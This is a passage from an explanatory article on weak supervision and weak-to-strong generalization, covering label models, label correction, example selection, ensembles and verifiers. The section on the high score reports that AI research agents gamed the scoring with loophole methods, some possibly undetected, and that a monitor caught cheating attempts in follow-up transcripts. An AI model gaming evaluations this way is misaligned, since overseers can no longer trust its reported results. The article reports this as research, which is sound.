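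| MDL curriculum | Starts with the supervisor's most confident labels, then uses all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples on which the student's loss falls least | 0.62 |

Every method except the MDL curriculum uses information from the student to decide how far to trust each label. The MDL curriculum, which is not a new idea, trains for two rounds on the confident half of the data, then for three rounds on all of it at half the learning rate. One of the human-tuned baselines also trained on confident labels, but no human-tuned baseline scored above 0.23. The large difference between these two similar methods suggests that the details of training matter a great deal on this task.

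### EM Posterior, step by step

EM Posterior is the closest of these methods to a label model because it treats the supervisor as a source of unknown reliability and estimates when to trust its labels.

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the student which reply is better. Use several differently worded prompts, and present the replies in both orders. The average answer gives a *prior*, the probability that reply A is better before we look at the supervisor's vote.
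2. Describe each pair of replies by four features: how confident the supervisor is, how strongly the student prefers one reply, how much its answers vary between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate how the supervisor's error rate depends on these features, by finding the error rates that make its observed votes most probable given the priors.
4. Combine the prior with the supervisor's vote by Bayes' rule. The result, the *posterior*, is a corrected weak label. The method then adjusts how sharp these probabilities are.
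5. Fine-tune the student on the corrected labels. Use its new predictions to estimate the error rates again, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 60% chance of being better, but the supervisor votes for B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one, the posterior for A is proportional to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and for B to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The corrected label is B, with a probability of 61%. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time, the figures are 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, so the corrected label is A. If the supervisor were guessing, the posterior would equal the student's prior.

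The name refers to expectation-maximization, the procedure that Dawid and Skene also used, but the two methods differ in several ways.

| | Dawid–Skene | EM Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of information | Votes from several sources | One supervisor's votes and the student's own judgement |
| Error rates | The same for every example | Different for each example |
| Prior | How common each class is | The student's answer on that example |
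| Between rounds | Recounts each source's errors | Retrains the student and re-estimates the supervisor's errors |

*DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on training models for biological reasoning, divides research on imperfect labels into methods that aggregate conflicting labels and methods that transfer supervision to another model. EM Posterior does both, since it merges two estimates of each label into one and then uses the merged labels to train a model that had supplied one of the estimates.

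With only one supervisor, the method can't estimate accuracy from agreement between sources, so it has to use the student's prior instead. If the supervisor votes for A more often on pairs where the student prefers A, the method treats the supervisor as informative. But the two models could also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies, and the method would then count that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

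The error model is also not quite a proper probability model, because one of its features, whether the supervisor agrees with the student, depends on the vote whose probability the model is supposed to give. This doesn't stop the method from working, but we should judge it by its results and not by the theory behind Bayes' rule.

EleutherAI also relabelled the training data with a trained student and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, without modelling the supervisor's errors. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds the student might learn whatever function is most salient to it, even if it is unrelated to the task.

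*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses label correction more generally. In this analysis, a model uses the weak labels to infer which of several hidden concepts the task is about, then relabels the data. This can remove much of the labels' bias if they are clearly incompatible with the wrong concepts. But if the supervisor's errors make even the right concept look unlikely, a large error can remain.

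### Testing the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to judging answers to math problems and programming tasks. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code for the agents' best method. The code result is still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code.

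They also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset about the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both describe this as a test of the agents' best method. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the method that scored 0.97 would have transferred.

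Wen and colleagues blame the prior, because the base model showed only weak preferences between the replies. By Bayes' rule, if the student gives reply A a 52% chance and a supervisor who is right 70% of the time votes for B, the posterior for A is only 32%. With priors this close to one half, the corrected labels nearly always match the original ones, so the student learns little more than it would have from the supervisor alone.

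The base model might still have known which replies were better. Wen and colleagues asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first, or scoring its answers in another way, would have elicited stronger preferences. If so, the method failed at its first step, which is itself a form of elicitation. They have not tested this explanation.

### How much the high score shows

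The human researchers tuned four existing methods for a week, while the AI agents could invent new ones, started with the humans' implementations, and had far more working time. The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is therefore not a direct comparison of human and AI researchers.

The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and see the test score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore worked as a validation set. This inflates the winning score. For instance, if a method's PGR varied by about 0.05 from run to run, we would expect the best of 100 equally good runs to score about 0.13 above their average. Luck of that size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could turn a good result into a nearly perfect one.

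The agents sometimes raised their scores by methods unrelated to learning from weak labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had foreseen these methods, and new ones appeared after they tried to close the loopholes, so some may have gone undetected.

The transfer to math is the best evidence that the top method didn't win the search by chance, because the agents developed it without using the math data. But this evidence comes from one pair of small models, and a method that relies on this student's particular strengths might need major changes to work with another student.

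In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up with stricter checks, in which agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. These results make automated alignment research look more reliable, but the agents chose and built their own training data, so the study provides little evidence of how much a student can recover from a weak supervisor's labels.

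Finally, the search relied on clean labels. The agents never saw them directly, but the server needed them to calculate every PGR score, and the agents used those scores to decide which ideas to pursue. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against clean labels many times, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. People overseeing a system whose answers they can't check would have no such score.

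## Which supervisors and which examples teach the student most?

Labelling functions abstain when nothing in an example triggers them, so their writers have to trade coverage against accuracy. Broader rules label more examples but make more mistakes. Weak supervision pipelines used to train the student on every label the rules produced. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) found in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* that discarding a large part of those labels usually gives a better student.

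### Keeping examples whose neighbours agree

They chose what to keep with the *cut statistic*, an older heuristic for spotting mislabelled examples.

1. Turn every weakly labelled example into a vector with a pretrained model such as BERT, and link it to its 20 nearest neighbours. The closer the neighbour, the heavier the link.
2. Call a link *cut* if the two examples have different weak labels, and add up the weights of each example's cut links.
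3. Subtract the total we would expect if the weak labels were random, and divide by the standard deviation. This gives each example a score.
4. Train the student on the examples with the lowest scores, for instance the lowest 60%.

Suppose half of the weak labels are positive and a review has 20 equally distant neighbours. Random labels would cut ten of its links on average, with a standard deviation of 2.24. A review with two cut links scores (2 − 10) / 2.24, or about −3.6, and a review with twelve scores about 0.9. If the "incredible" rule labels "an incredible burden" positive, that review probably sits among complaints that other rules have labelled negative, so it gets a high score and drops out.

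The method depends on the same geometry as expansion, because a wrong label stands out only if the example has correctly labelled neighbours. If the rules give a whole neighbourhood the same wrong label, no links there are cut, and all the mislabelled examples get excellent scores.

Lang and colleagues tested the cut statistic on seven text datasets from *WRENCH*, with five label models and two students, BERT and RoBERTa. Selecting examples with it improved the student in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the average gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. The largest gain was 19 points, on a relation-extraction task where BERT rose from 72.0 to 91.1 with labels from data programming. Selection raised BERT's average with majority-vote labels from 79.5 to 82.1, which was higher than its average with any other label model, with or without selection.

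These gains are a little surprising, because the student started from the same pretrained vectors as the cut statistic and could have corrected the same labels by itself. The gains also relied on clean validation labels to choose how much of the data to keep, but 100 labels were enough to preserve most of the benefit. Always keeping 60% gave a median gain of 1.7 points without using clean labels for that choice.

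On Yelp reviews, the cut statistic selected more accurate subsets than the more obvious approach of keeping the labels about which the label model is most confident. This held for all five label models. Giving each suspicious example the majority label of its neighbours, instead of discarding it, largely failed to improve either the labels or the student. Lang and colleagues suggest that weak labels may be mostly wrong near the boundary between two classes, where relabelling would spread the errors and discarding would only lose some data.

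A theorem in the same paper describes the trade-off for the case in which the rules and the student use different views of each example, such as a radiologist's report and an X-ray, and the views are independent given the true label. Let α be the share of positive weak labels that are wrong and γ the share of negative ones. If the balance between positive and negative labels stays the same, the bound on the student's extra error is proportional to

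1 / ((1 − α − γ) × √(number of labels kept))

Keeping 60% of the labels shrinks the square root, which raises the bound by a factor of 1.29. Selection is worthwhile only if it raises 1 − α − γ by a larger factor. For example, if a quarter of the labels of each kind are wrong at first, the error rate among the kept labels has to fall below about 18%.

The vectors used to select examples also affect the student's score. With majority-vote labels on IMDb film reviews, BERT scored 78.3 without selection and 81.9 with it. The same student scored 87.2 when the vectors came from a version of BERT already fine-tuned on another sentiment dataset. That version had learned from clean labels, so part of the gain came from supervision on a related task.

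*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applies selection to language models that supervise other language models. It uses a classifier trained on questions from a separate dataset to select where to use the weak labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this method had a higher PGR than the confidence loss on science questions (71% versus 59%), yes-or-no reading questions (41% versus 33%), and commonsense reading (45% versus 21%).

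### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

Selecting for accuracy may favour easy examples, from which the student learns little beyond what its supervisor can already do. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that the most useful examples contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a hard one that only the student can use.

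A review might read, "A horrible film. I checked my watch before the titles had finished." The keyword rule labels it negative because of "horrible". A student that can represent the second sentence can learn that people who check their watches tend to dislike the film. It can then classify a review that mentions only the watch, which the rule can't do.

| Kind of example | Weak labels | What the student can learn |
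|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern only | Mostly right | The pattern the supervisor already uses |
| Hard pattern only | Little better than guesses | Very little, because the labels are too noisy |
| Both patterns (overlap) | Mostly right | The hard pattern |

The *overlap density* of a dataset is the share of examples that contain both patterns. If a million weakly labelled reviews include only 1,000 overlap examples, the student effectively has 1,000 examples for learning the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues also adapt the expansion theorem to this setting, where correctly labelled overlap examples are the neighbours that help a robust student correct the labels of hard-only examples.

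*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a similar split in a mathematical model, where the student learns easy, task-specific features from the supervisor and hard features from its own broader pretraining.

**Finding the overlap.** Datasets don't label which examples contain both patterns, so Shin and colleagues start by ranking the examples by the supervisor's confidence. A statistical test then finds the point where confidence drops sharply. The algorithm treats every example below that point as hard-only, because the supervisor should have low confidence when an example contains no pattern it has learned.

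The next step compares each remaining example with the hard-only group. An example's overlap score is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between its vector and that of any hard-only example. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector measures the easy pattern and the second the hard one. A hard-only example might be (0, 2), an overlap example (2, 2) and an easy-only example (2, 0). The inner product with the hard-only example is then 4 for the overlap example and 0 for the easy-only one. The same kind of test then separates high scores from low ones. In real data the vectors are noisy. For an idealized case, Shin and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of ranking two examples wrongly, and this bound grows with the noise and the number of dimensions.

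**Choosing where to get data.** Suppose that several sources offer unlabelled text and we can afford only a limited amount. We want the source with the most overlap, but we can only estimate each source's density by sampling from it. The proposed algorithm tries each source once and then repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

estimated overlap density + √(2 log *T* / number of times tried)

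where *T* is the total number of rounds. The second term favours sources that the algorithm has rarely tried. With 25 rounds, a source that has an estimated density of 0.9 after nine tries scores 0.9 + 0.85 = 1.75. One with a density of 0.1 after two tries scores 0.1 + 1.79 = 1.89, so it gets another try. If its estimate stays at 0.1, its score falls to 1.56 and the algorithm returns to the better source. The expected gap between the overlap density collected and that of the best source shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

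Shin and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets, training only a linear classifier on the larger model's activations. They also trained a small network on Snorkel's labels for nine *WRENCH* datasets. In both settings, the student generally improved as they raised the proportion of detected overlap examples in its training data from 0% to 100%. On some datasets, the student did worse than its supervisor because there were too few overlap examples or the detection was too noisy. On others it roughly matched or slightly beat its supervisor, and on the most favourable datasets it came close to a student trained on clean labels.

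In these experiments, the same algorithm both defined the overlap and controlled it, so the results can't show that the detected examples contain two patterns. Synthetic data gives a cleaner test because the experimenters know each example's type. The largest gains in that test were on hard-only examples, as the theory predicts.

The source-selection algorithm beat random sampling on Amazon reviews and a dialogue dataset, but Shin and colleagues had built the two sources themselves, with overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1. They warn that we shouldn't always expect such results. Real sources are likely to differ less in overlap density.

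### Combining several weak models

Weak language models can also improve one another's labels. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts AdaBoost, which trains weak classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

Their method starts from questions with correct answers and gives every token (a word or part of a word) in those answers the same weight. It draws tokens in proportion to their weights, fine-tunes a weak model on them and checks which tokens the model still gets wrong. If ε is the model's weighted error rate and ε₀ is the error rate of the pretrained model before fine-tuning, the new model's vote counts for

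α = log((1 − ε) / ε) − log((1 − ε₀) / ε₀)

This is the log-odds weight from the section on label models, measured relative to the pretrained model's performance instead of chance. If fine-tuning has cut the error rate from 50% to 20%, α is log 4. The method then multiplies the weight of each token the model got wrong by 4, so that the next model trains on more of them. It generates the answer to a new question by adding up the models' weighted probabilities for each token.

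Agrawal and colleagues combined up to five copies of Qwen2.5-3B and used them to supervise Qwen2.5-7B. The student trained on the weak labels together with the clean labels that the weak models had used.

| Accuracy (%) | Science (ARC) | Qualitative reasoning (Quartz) | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model | 54.02 | 81.25 | 61.74 |
| Ensemble | 57.04 | 85.20 | 64.00 |
| Student, clean labels only | 56.04 | 83.47 | 62.90 |
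| Student, plus one model's labels | 56.74 | 84.95 | 62.90 |
| Student, plus the ensemble's labels | 58.70 | 88.10 | 65.00 |
| Student, clean labels throughout | 59.39 | 88.78 | 65.87 |

The ensemble's labels improved the student by 2.0, 3.2 and 2.1 points over a single model's labels. A single model's labels had added at most 1.5 points over the clean labels alone, and nothing in math, so these modest gains are large by comparison.

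The student's lead over its own supervisor shrank on all three datasets, for example from 2.7 points to 1.7 on the science questions. The student improved because its labels were better, and there is no sign that it corrected more of them.

Gains were mostly smaller when the clean labels covered only easy questions and the test used hard ones. The student gained 1.3 points in science and 2.4 in qualitative reasoning. For math, the paper's text gives 1.2 points, but its results table implies 3.9. The approach also needs clean labels throughout, because the algorithm uses them to find the mistakes it concentrates on.

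### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Accuracy doesn't fully determine how much a supervisor helps. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the supervisor's mistakes were to the student's before weak training. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

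Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student 80%, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 81%, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more from supervisors that were less similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. When they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. They stress that the correlation does not establish cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

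They also compared the students with ones trained on clean labels. On questions that the clean-label student got wrong and the supervisor got right, the weakly trained student was right 42% of the time. They conclude that it had learned things from the supervisor that clean-label training didn't bring out. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second student trained on clean labels would probably also get some of the questions right. But if the effect is real, the clean-label score in the PGR formula isn't a true upper limit.

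### What the student inherits

Li and Cai explain exactly why accuracy can mislead when a student learns by projection. As in the earlier example of star ratings, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. Its own error is therefore

student's error = inherited error + the part of the truth it can't represent

The filtered part doesn't appear in this formula, however large it is.

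Suppose that a group of supervisors has an average squared error of 5. Of this, 4 comes from reviewers' usernames, which the students can't represent, and 1 from the length of the review, which they can. The students also can't represent part of the true ratings, which adds 2 to their error. The students' average error is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, which is lower than the supervisors' 5. If 4 came from length and 1 from usernames instead, the supervisors' average error would still be 5, but the students' would be 4 + 2 = 6.

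The best weights for several supervisors can change just as much. Imagine two whose errors are unrelated.

| | Total error | Inherited | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Supervisor 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Weighting each supervisor by the inverse of its total error produces the most accurate weak labels. This gives supervisor 2 a weight of 10/11, and the student inherits an error of about 0.83. Weighting each supervisor by the inverse of only the error the student inherits from it gives supervisor 1 the 10/11 instead, and the student's inherited error falls to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the first error to the second can be arbitrarily large.

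Variety among supervisors can likewise make the weak labels more accurate without helping the student. If one supervisor favours certain usernames and another penalizes them equally, averaging the two cancels the error. But the student would have ignored usernames anyway, so it gains nothing. The supervisors' differences help this student only if they cancel errors it would otherwise learn.

It would also be a mistake to choose the supervisor that the student improves on most. A student improves more on a supervisor with a filtered error of 5 and an inherited error of 4 than on one with a filtered error of 1 and an inherited error of 0.1, but the second supervisor produces a far more accurate student.

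### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

We could find the best weights if we knew the inherited errors, but these depend on the unknown truth. Li and Cai's two situations from earlier, where the same misfit went with opposite gains, also show that unlabelled data can't determine the weights.

Let *u*, *z* and *v* be three features of each example, set by independent coin tosses to +1 or −1. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*. The two supervisors' predictions are

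*g*₁ = 2*u* + *z* + *v*

*g*₂ = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

In world A the truth is ½*u* + *v*, and in world B it is −½*u* − *v*. The inputs and the supervisors' predictions are the same in both worlds, and so is every student we could train on them.

If supervisor 1 has weight *t* and supervisor 2 has weight 1 − *t*, the student drops *v* and learns (4*t* − 2)*u* + *z*. In world A, its squared error is

(4*t* − 2 − ½)² + 1 + 1

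where the first 1 comes from *z*, which the student wrongly includes, and the second from *v*, which it can't represent. The error is smallest when 4*t* − 2 = ½, so *t* = 5/8. In world B the first term becomes (4*t* − 2 + ½)², and the best value is *t* = 3/8.

| Weights (supervisor 1, supervisor 2) | Student's error in world A | Student's error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| (5/8, 3/8) | 2 | 3 |
| (3/8, 5/8) | 3 | 2 |
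| (1/2, 1/2) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (1, 0) | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| (0, 1) | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If we have only unlabelled data, we have to choose the weights without knowing whether we are in world A or world B. With *b* = 4*t* − 2, the student's error exceeds the minimum by (*b* − ½)² in world A and (*b* + ½)² in world B. These average *b*² + ¼, so the excess must be at least ¼ in one of the worlds. Equal weights give *b* = 0 and an excess of exactly ¼ in both, so without further information we can't improve on them in the worst case.

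Label models seemed to avoid this problem by assuming that errors are conditionally independent and that most sources are more accurate than chance. Li and Cai show that a similar assumption helps here if it applies to what the student learns. Each supervisor's output must be a multiple of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with what the student learns from any of the other supervisors. With at least three supervisors, the unlabelled data then leave only one number undetermined, but they can't confirm that the assumption holds.

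Comparing what the two models' internal representations cover can also help predict how well the student will perform. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) presents a theory in which the supervisor's errors do lasting harm where the student's representation covers a gap in the supervisor's. The theory also predicts that errors outside the student's main representation disappear on new examples, even if the student fitted them in training. The paper's measure of how much the student covers the supervisor's gaps needs no labels, and it correlated strongly with students' performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models.

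This is consistent with the two-worlds example, because Xue and colleagues use the supervisor's representation and assume a particular way of training on top of it, while in the example we have only the supervisor's predictions.

### What a few clean labels can settle

In the example, the best weights depend on a single unknown number, the coefficient of *u* in the truth. We can estimate it by multiplying each clean label by *u* and averaging. If the *n* labels are randomly chosen and error-free, the student's expected error exceeds the minimum by 1/*n*. Five labels therefore already give a lower expected error than equal weights, and 100 labels reduce the excess to 0.01. If we knew that A and B were the only possible worlds, one label would be enough.

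In general, choosing weights for *m* supervisors requires at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, because the weights have to add up to 1. Li and Cai prove that the expected excess error is at most

*V* × (*m* − 1) / *n*

where *V* is a limit on the average squared size of the clean labels for any given input. With five supervisors, *V* = 1 and 100 clean labels, the excess is at most 0.04, whether the student has a hundred features or a million. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate unless it has more information about the supervisors.

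If we instead train the student directly on the clean labels, it has to learn the whole task from them, and the number of labels it needs grows with the number of features that matter. Weak supervisors are therefore most useful when clean labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and some mixture of the supervisors is close to the truth. With enough clean labels, direct training works better, because even the best mixture of supervisors contains errors that reweighting can't remove.

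Clean labels can also show whether the student will improve on its supervisors, but this requires different information from finding the best weights. In the two-worlds example, the best weights depend on the coefficient of *u*, while the improvement depends on the coefficient of *v*.

These results hold for squared error and for a linear student trained with the same settings on every mixture of labels. They don't cover ordinary classification losses or full fine-tuning of a language model. The experiments are entirely synthetic. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how large the difference is for real models.

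Finally, the clean labels must come from the same range of examples the student will work on. If a kind of example makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 clean labels has a 37% chance of containing none.

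## Can a model's own answers serve as labelling functions?

A keyword rule can detect whether a comment contains "check out", but not whether the comment asks the reader to do something. A language model can answer both questions, and the expert only has to phrase them. Since 2022, researchers have used prompts as labelling functions and combined the answers as votes. More recently, they have used the same method to pick a correct answer from the many that a model produces.

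### From rules to questions

Smith and colleagues built each labelling function from a prompt template and a label map. The template puts the example into a question, such as "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?", and the map turns the reply into a vote or an abstention. Here "yes" is a vote for spam. Any other reply is an abstention, because spam and honest comments can both lack a request. The rest of the pipeline is unchanged, with RoBERTa as the student.

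Asking a model a question can catch more examples than a keyword rule, but with more false positives. A rule that flagged YouTube comments containing variations of "check out" caught only 45% of the spam, but everything it flagged was spam. Smith and colleagues asked T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, whether each comment contained those words. This caught 58% of the spam, because the model also responded to phrases with a similar meaning, but only 76% of the comments it flagged were spam.

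They translated the rules for three *WRENCH* datasets into questions. For example, a rule that looked for words such as "father" and "aunt" between two names became "Are these two people family members?", and a "yes" counted as a vote that the two people are not married. As a baseline, they labelled the data with one direct question, such as "Is the following comment spam?", and trained a student on those answers too.

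| Task | Original rules | One direct question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam YouTube comments (accuracy) | 94.9 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Spam text messages (F1) | 92.4 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Married couples in the news (F1) | 37.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

With T0++, asking several questions scored an average of 21 points higher than asking one direct question. It scored slightly lower than the original rules on spam and 25 points higher on married couples.

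Some of this gain comes from an expert's knowledge rather than from elicitation. The separate questions and label maps contain the expert's definition of spam, which the direct question lacks.

The method also worked much less well with three of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Asking several questions was consistently better than asking one only on the YouTube comments task, and it was worse with all three models on the married couples task. Babbage, one of the three, gave strongly correlated answers to the different questions, so merging its answers added little.

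Some models also tended to give one answer regardless of the text. Smith and colleagues corrected for this by running each prompt with an empty input, such as "N/A", and adjusting for the answer the model then tended to give. With T0++, the correction raised the score on married couples by 18 points but lowered it on YouTube comments by 3.4. Smith and colleagues also applied it to the direct questions, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

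### Asking better questions

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) merges a model's answers to several prompts to get better answers from the model itself, without training a student model. The model also writes the questions.

Suppose the task is to judge whether "John went to the park" is true, given a text in which John invites Mark to watch *Jurassic Park* at the theater. An ordinary prompt asks the model to output "True" or "False". Arora and colleagues instead have the model turn the claim into a question, such as "Where did John go?", and then answer it from the text. They build three to six of these two-step chains per task, varying the style of question and the worked examples. A label model then combines the answers, accounting for chains that tend to make the same mistakes.

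Open questions may suit language models because they resemble the text the models learned from. In a sample of GPT-J's pretraining data, open questions were about 1,000 times as common as instructions to output "True or False".

With this method, GPT-J matched or exceeded the published results of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 15 of 20 benchmarks. Averaged over all 20, GPT-J scored 48.3 with ordinary prompts, 59.7 with a typical chain and 63.9 with merged chains, compared with 63.0 for GPT-3. Better questions therefore contributed more than merging did. The comparison with GPT-3 favours GPT-J, because GPT-3 was tested with the older kind of prompt.

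The gains were largest when the text contained all the information needed to answer, and smaller when the model had to recall a fact. On Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, GPT-J scored 19.6, compared with 29.9 for GPT-3. Rewording a question can help a model use what it has learned, but it can't supply facts the model never stored.

### Correcting answers with nearby examples

Without clean labels, it is hard to tell whether a new prompt is better than the old one. *Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore corrects the model's answers without changing the prompt.

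1. Ask the model for a yes-or-no answer on every example.
2. Turn the examples into vectors with several smaller pretrained models, and find each example's nearest neighbours in each set of vectors.
3. For each set, average the model's answers on the neighbours. If the average is higher than for the whole dataset, count it as a vote for "yes"; if it is lower, count it as a vote for "no".
4. Merge these votes with the model's original answer, using FlyingSquid's triplet method to weigh them.

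One prompt and two sets of vectors are enough to give the three sources that the triplet method requires.

If the model has an independent 70% chance of being right on each of ten neighbours, a majority vote among them is right 85% of the time, tied 10% and wrong 5%. But if the model is wrong on 70% of the examples in that region, the vote is wrong 85% of the time, and the neighbours will usually outvote a correct answer. The cut statistic also fails in regions where the model is mostly wrong.

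In tests on up to 95 tasks, the average gain was 7.3 points for GPT-JT, an open model, and 4.9 points of F1 for GPT-3.5. Guha and colleagues chose tasks for which sentence vectors capture the relevant information, so we should expect smaller gains on other tasks.

### What followed

Much of this early work compensated for models that misread instructions or favoured one answer. Current models follow detailed instructions far better, so splitting "Is this spam?" into ten questions would probably help less today. But researchers still treat prompts as labelling functions. *CARE* (2026), for instance, describes each prompt or model that evaluates an answer as a labelling function.

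Models can also write labelling functions. In *ScriptoriumWS*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, write them as short programs, which people can inspect and run on new data with almost no computation. On text messages, coverage rose from 40.5% with hand-written functions to 100%, and the average F1 across five label models rose from 0.12 to 0.62. However, none of the prompting strategies matched the hand-written functions on IMDb reviews or news topics.

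### Recognizing a correct answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, solved 78.0% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH500 when it answered each one once. When it gave 100 answers to each problem, at least one answer was right for 98.6% of the problems. The difficulty is then to recognize which answer is right.

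*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, minus the share for which a selection method picks a correct answer. A perfect verifier would close the gap. Some tasks have such a verifier, as formal proofs do with Lean, but most answers can't be checked this way.

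Weak verifiers are easier to find. A reward model gives an answer a score, and a language model prompted as a judge classifies it as correct or incorrect. Both often accept wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which uses these verifiers as labelling functions. Each example is a question paired with one candidate answer, and its label is "correct" or "incorrect".

1. **Rescale the scores.** Some verifiers give probabilities and others give scores on unrelated scales, so Weaver maps all of them to a range from 0 to 1.
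2. **Turn scores into votes.** A score above a threshold becomes a vote for "correct". The threshold comes from a small labelled development set.
3. **Drop poor verifiers.** If between 20% and 80% of all the answers are correct, Weaver drops any verifier that approves less than 20% or more than 80% of them. If correct answers are rarer or more common than that, it drops only verifiers that lean heavily the opposite way.
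4. **Estimate reliability.** A label model estimates how often each remaining verifier approves correct answers and rejects wrong ones, from how the verifiers vote together. The development set supplies the overall share of correct answers.
5. **Choose an answer.** Weaver combines the votes by Bayes' rule and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose half of the candidate answers are correct. Verifier A approves 90% of the correct answers but also 60% of the wrong ones, while verifier B approves 60% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If only A approves an answer, the probability that it is correct is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54), or 40%. If only B approves it, the probability is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. Counting approvals would give both answers the same score.

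Dropping bad verifiers matters because label models assume that most sources beat chance. Someone who writes keyword rules can fix a bad one, but these verifiers are already trained models. In one test, dropping verifiers with very high or very low approval rates raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

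### How much Weaver recovers

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B produced 100 answers per question, and 33 open reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters evaluated them. The other two benchmarks were college-level questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and a sample from its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
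|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver beat the majority vote by 15.5 points and the simple average by 18.6, and came within 4.2 points of perfect selection. Weaver's average score was slightly higher than the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored with a single answer. With Llama 3.1 8B and verifiers no larger than 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for the majority vote.

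Weaver's lead over simple averaging depends heavily on which verifiers are averaged. The ten reward models in the table came from the top of a public leaderboard and evidently did not suit these tasks. In another of the paper's experiments, a stronger simple average reached 85.3%, against 87.9% for Weaver. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the choice of verifiers and only a few points from the weights.

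Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a student with about 400 million parameters, using Weaver's probabilities as weak labels. The student kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest. When they trained it on only 5% of the questions, it scored 42.6% on GPQA Diamond, no better than taking Llama's first answer. Even with 80%, it didn't surpass Weaver on any of the four benchmarks, so this student didn't correct Weaver's errors.

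### Where Weaver uses clean labels

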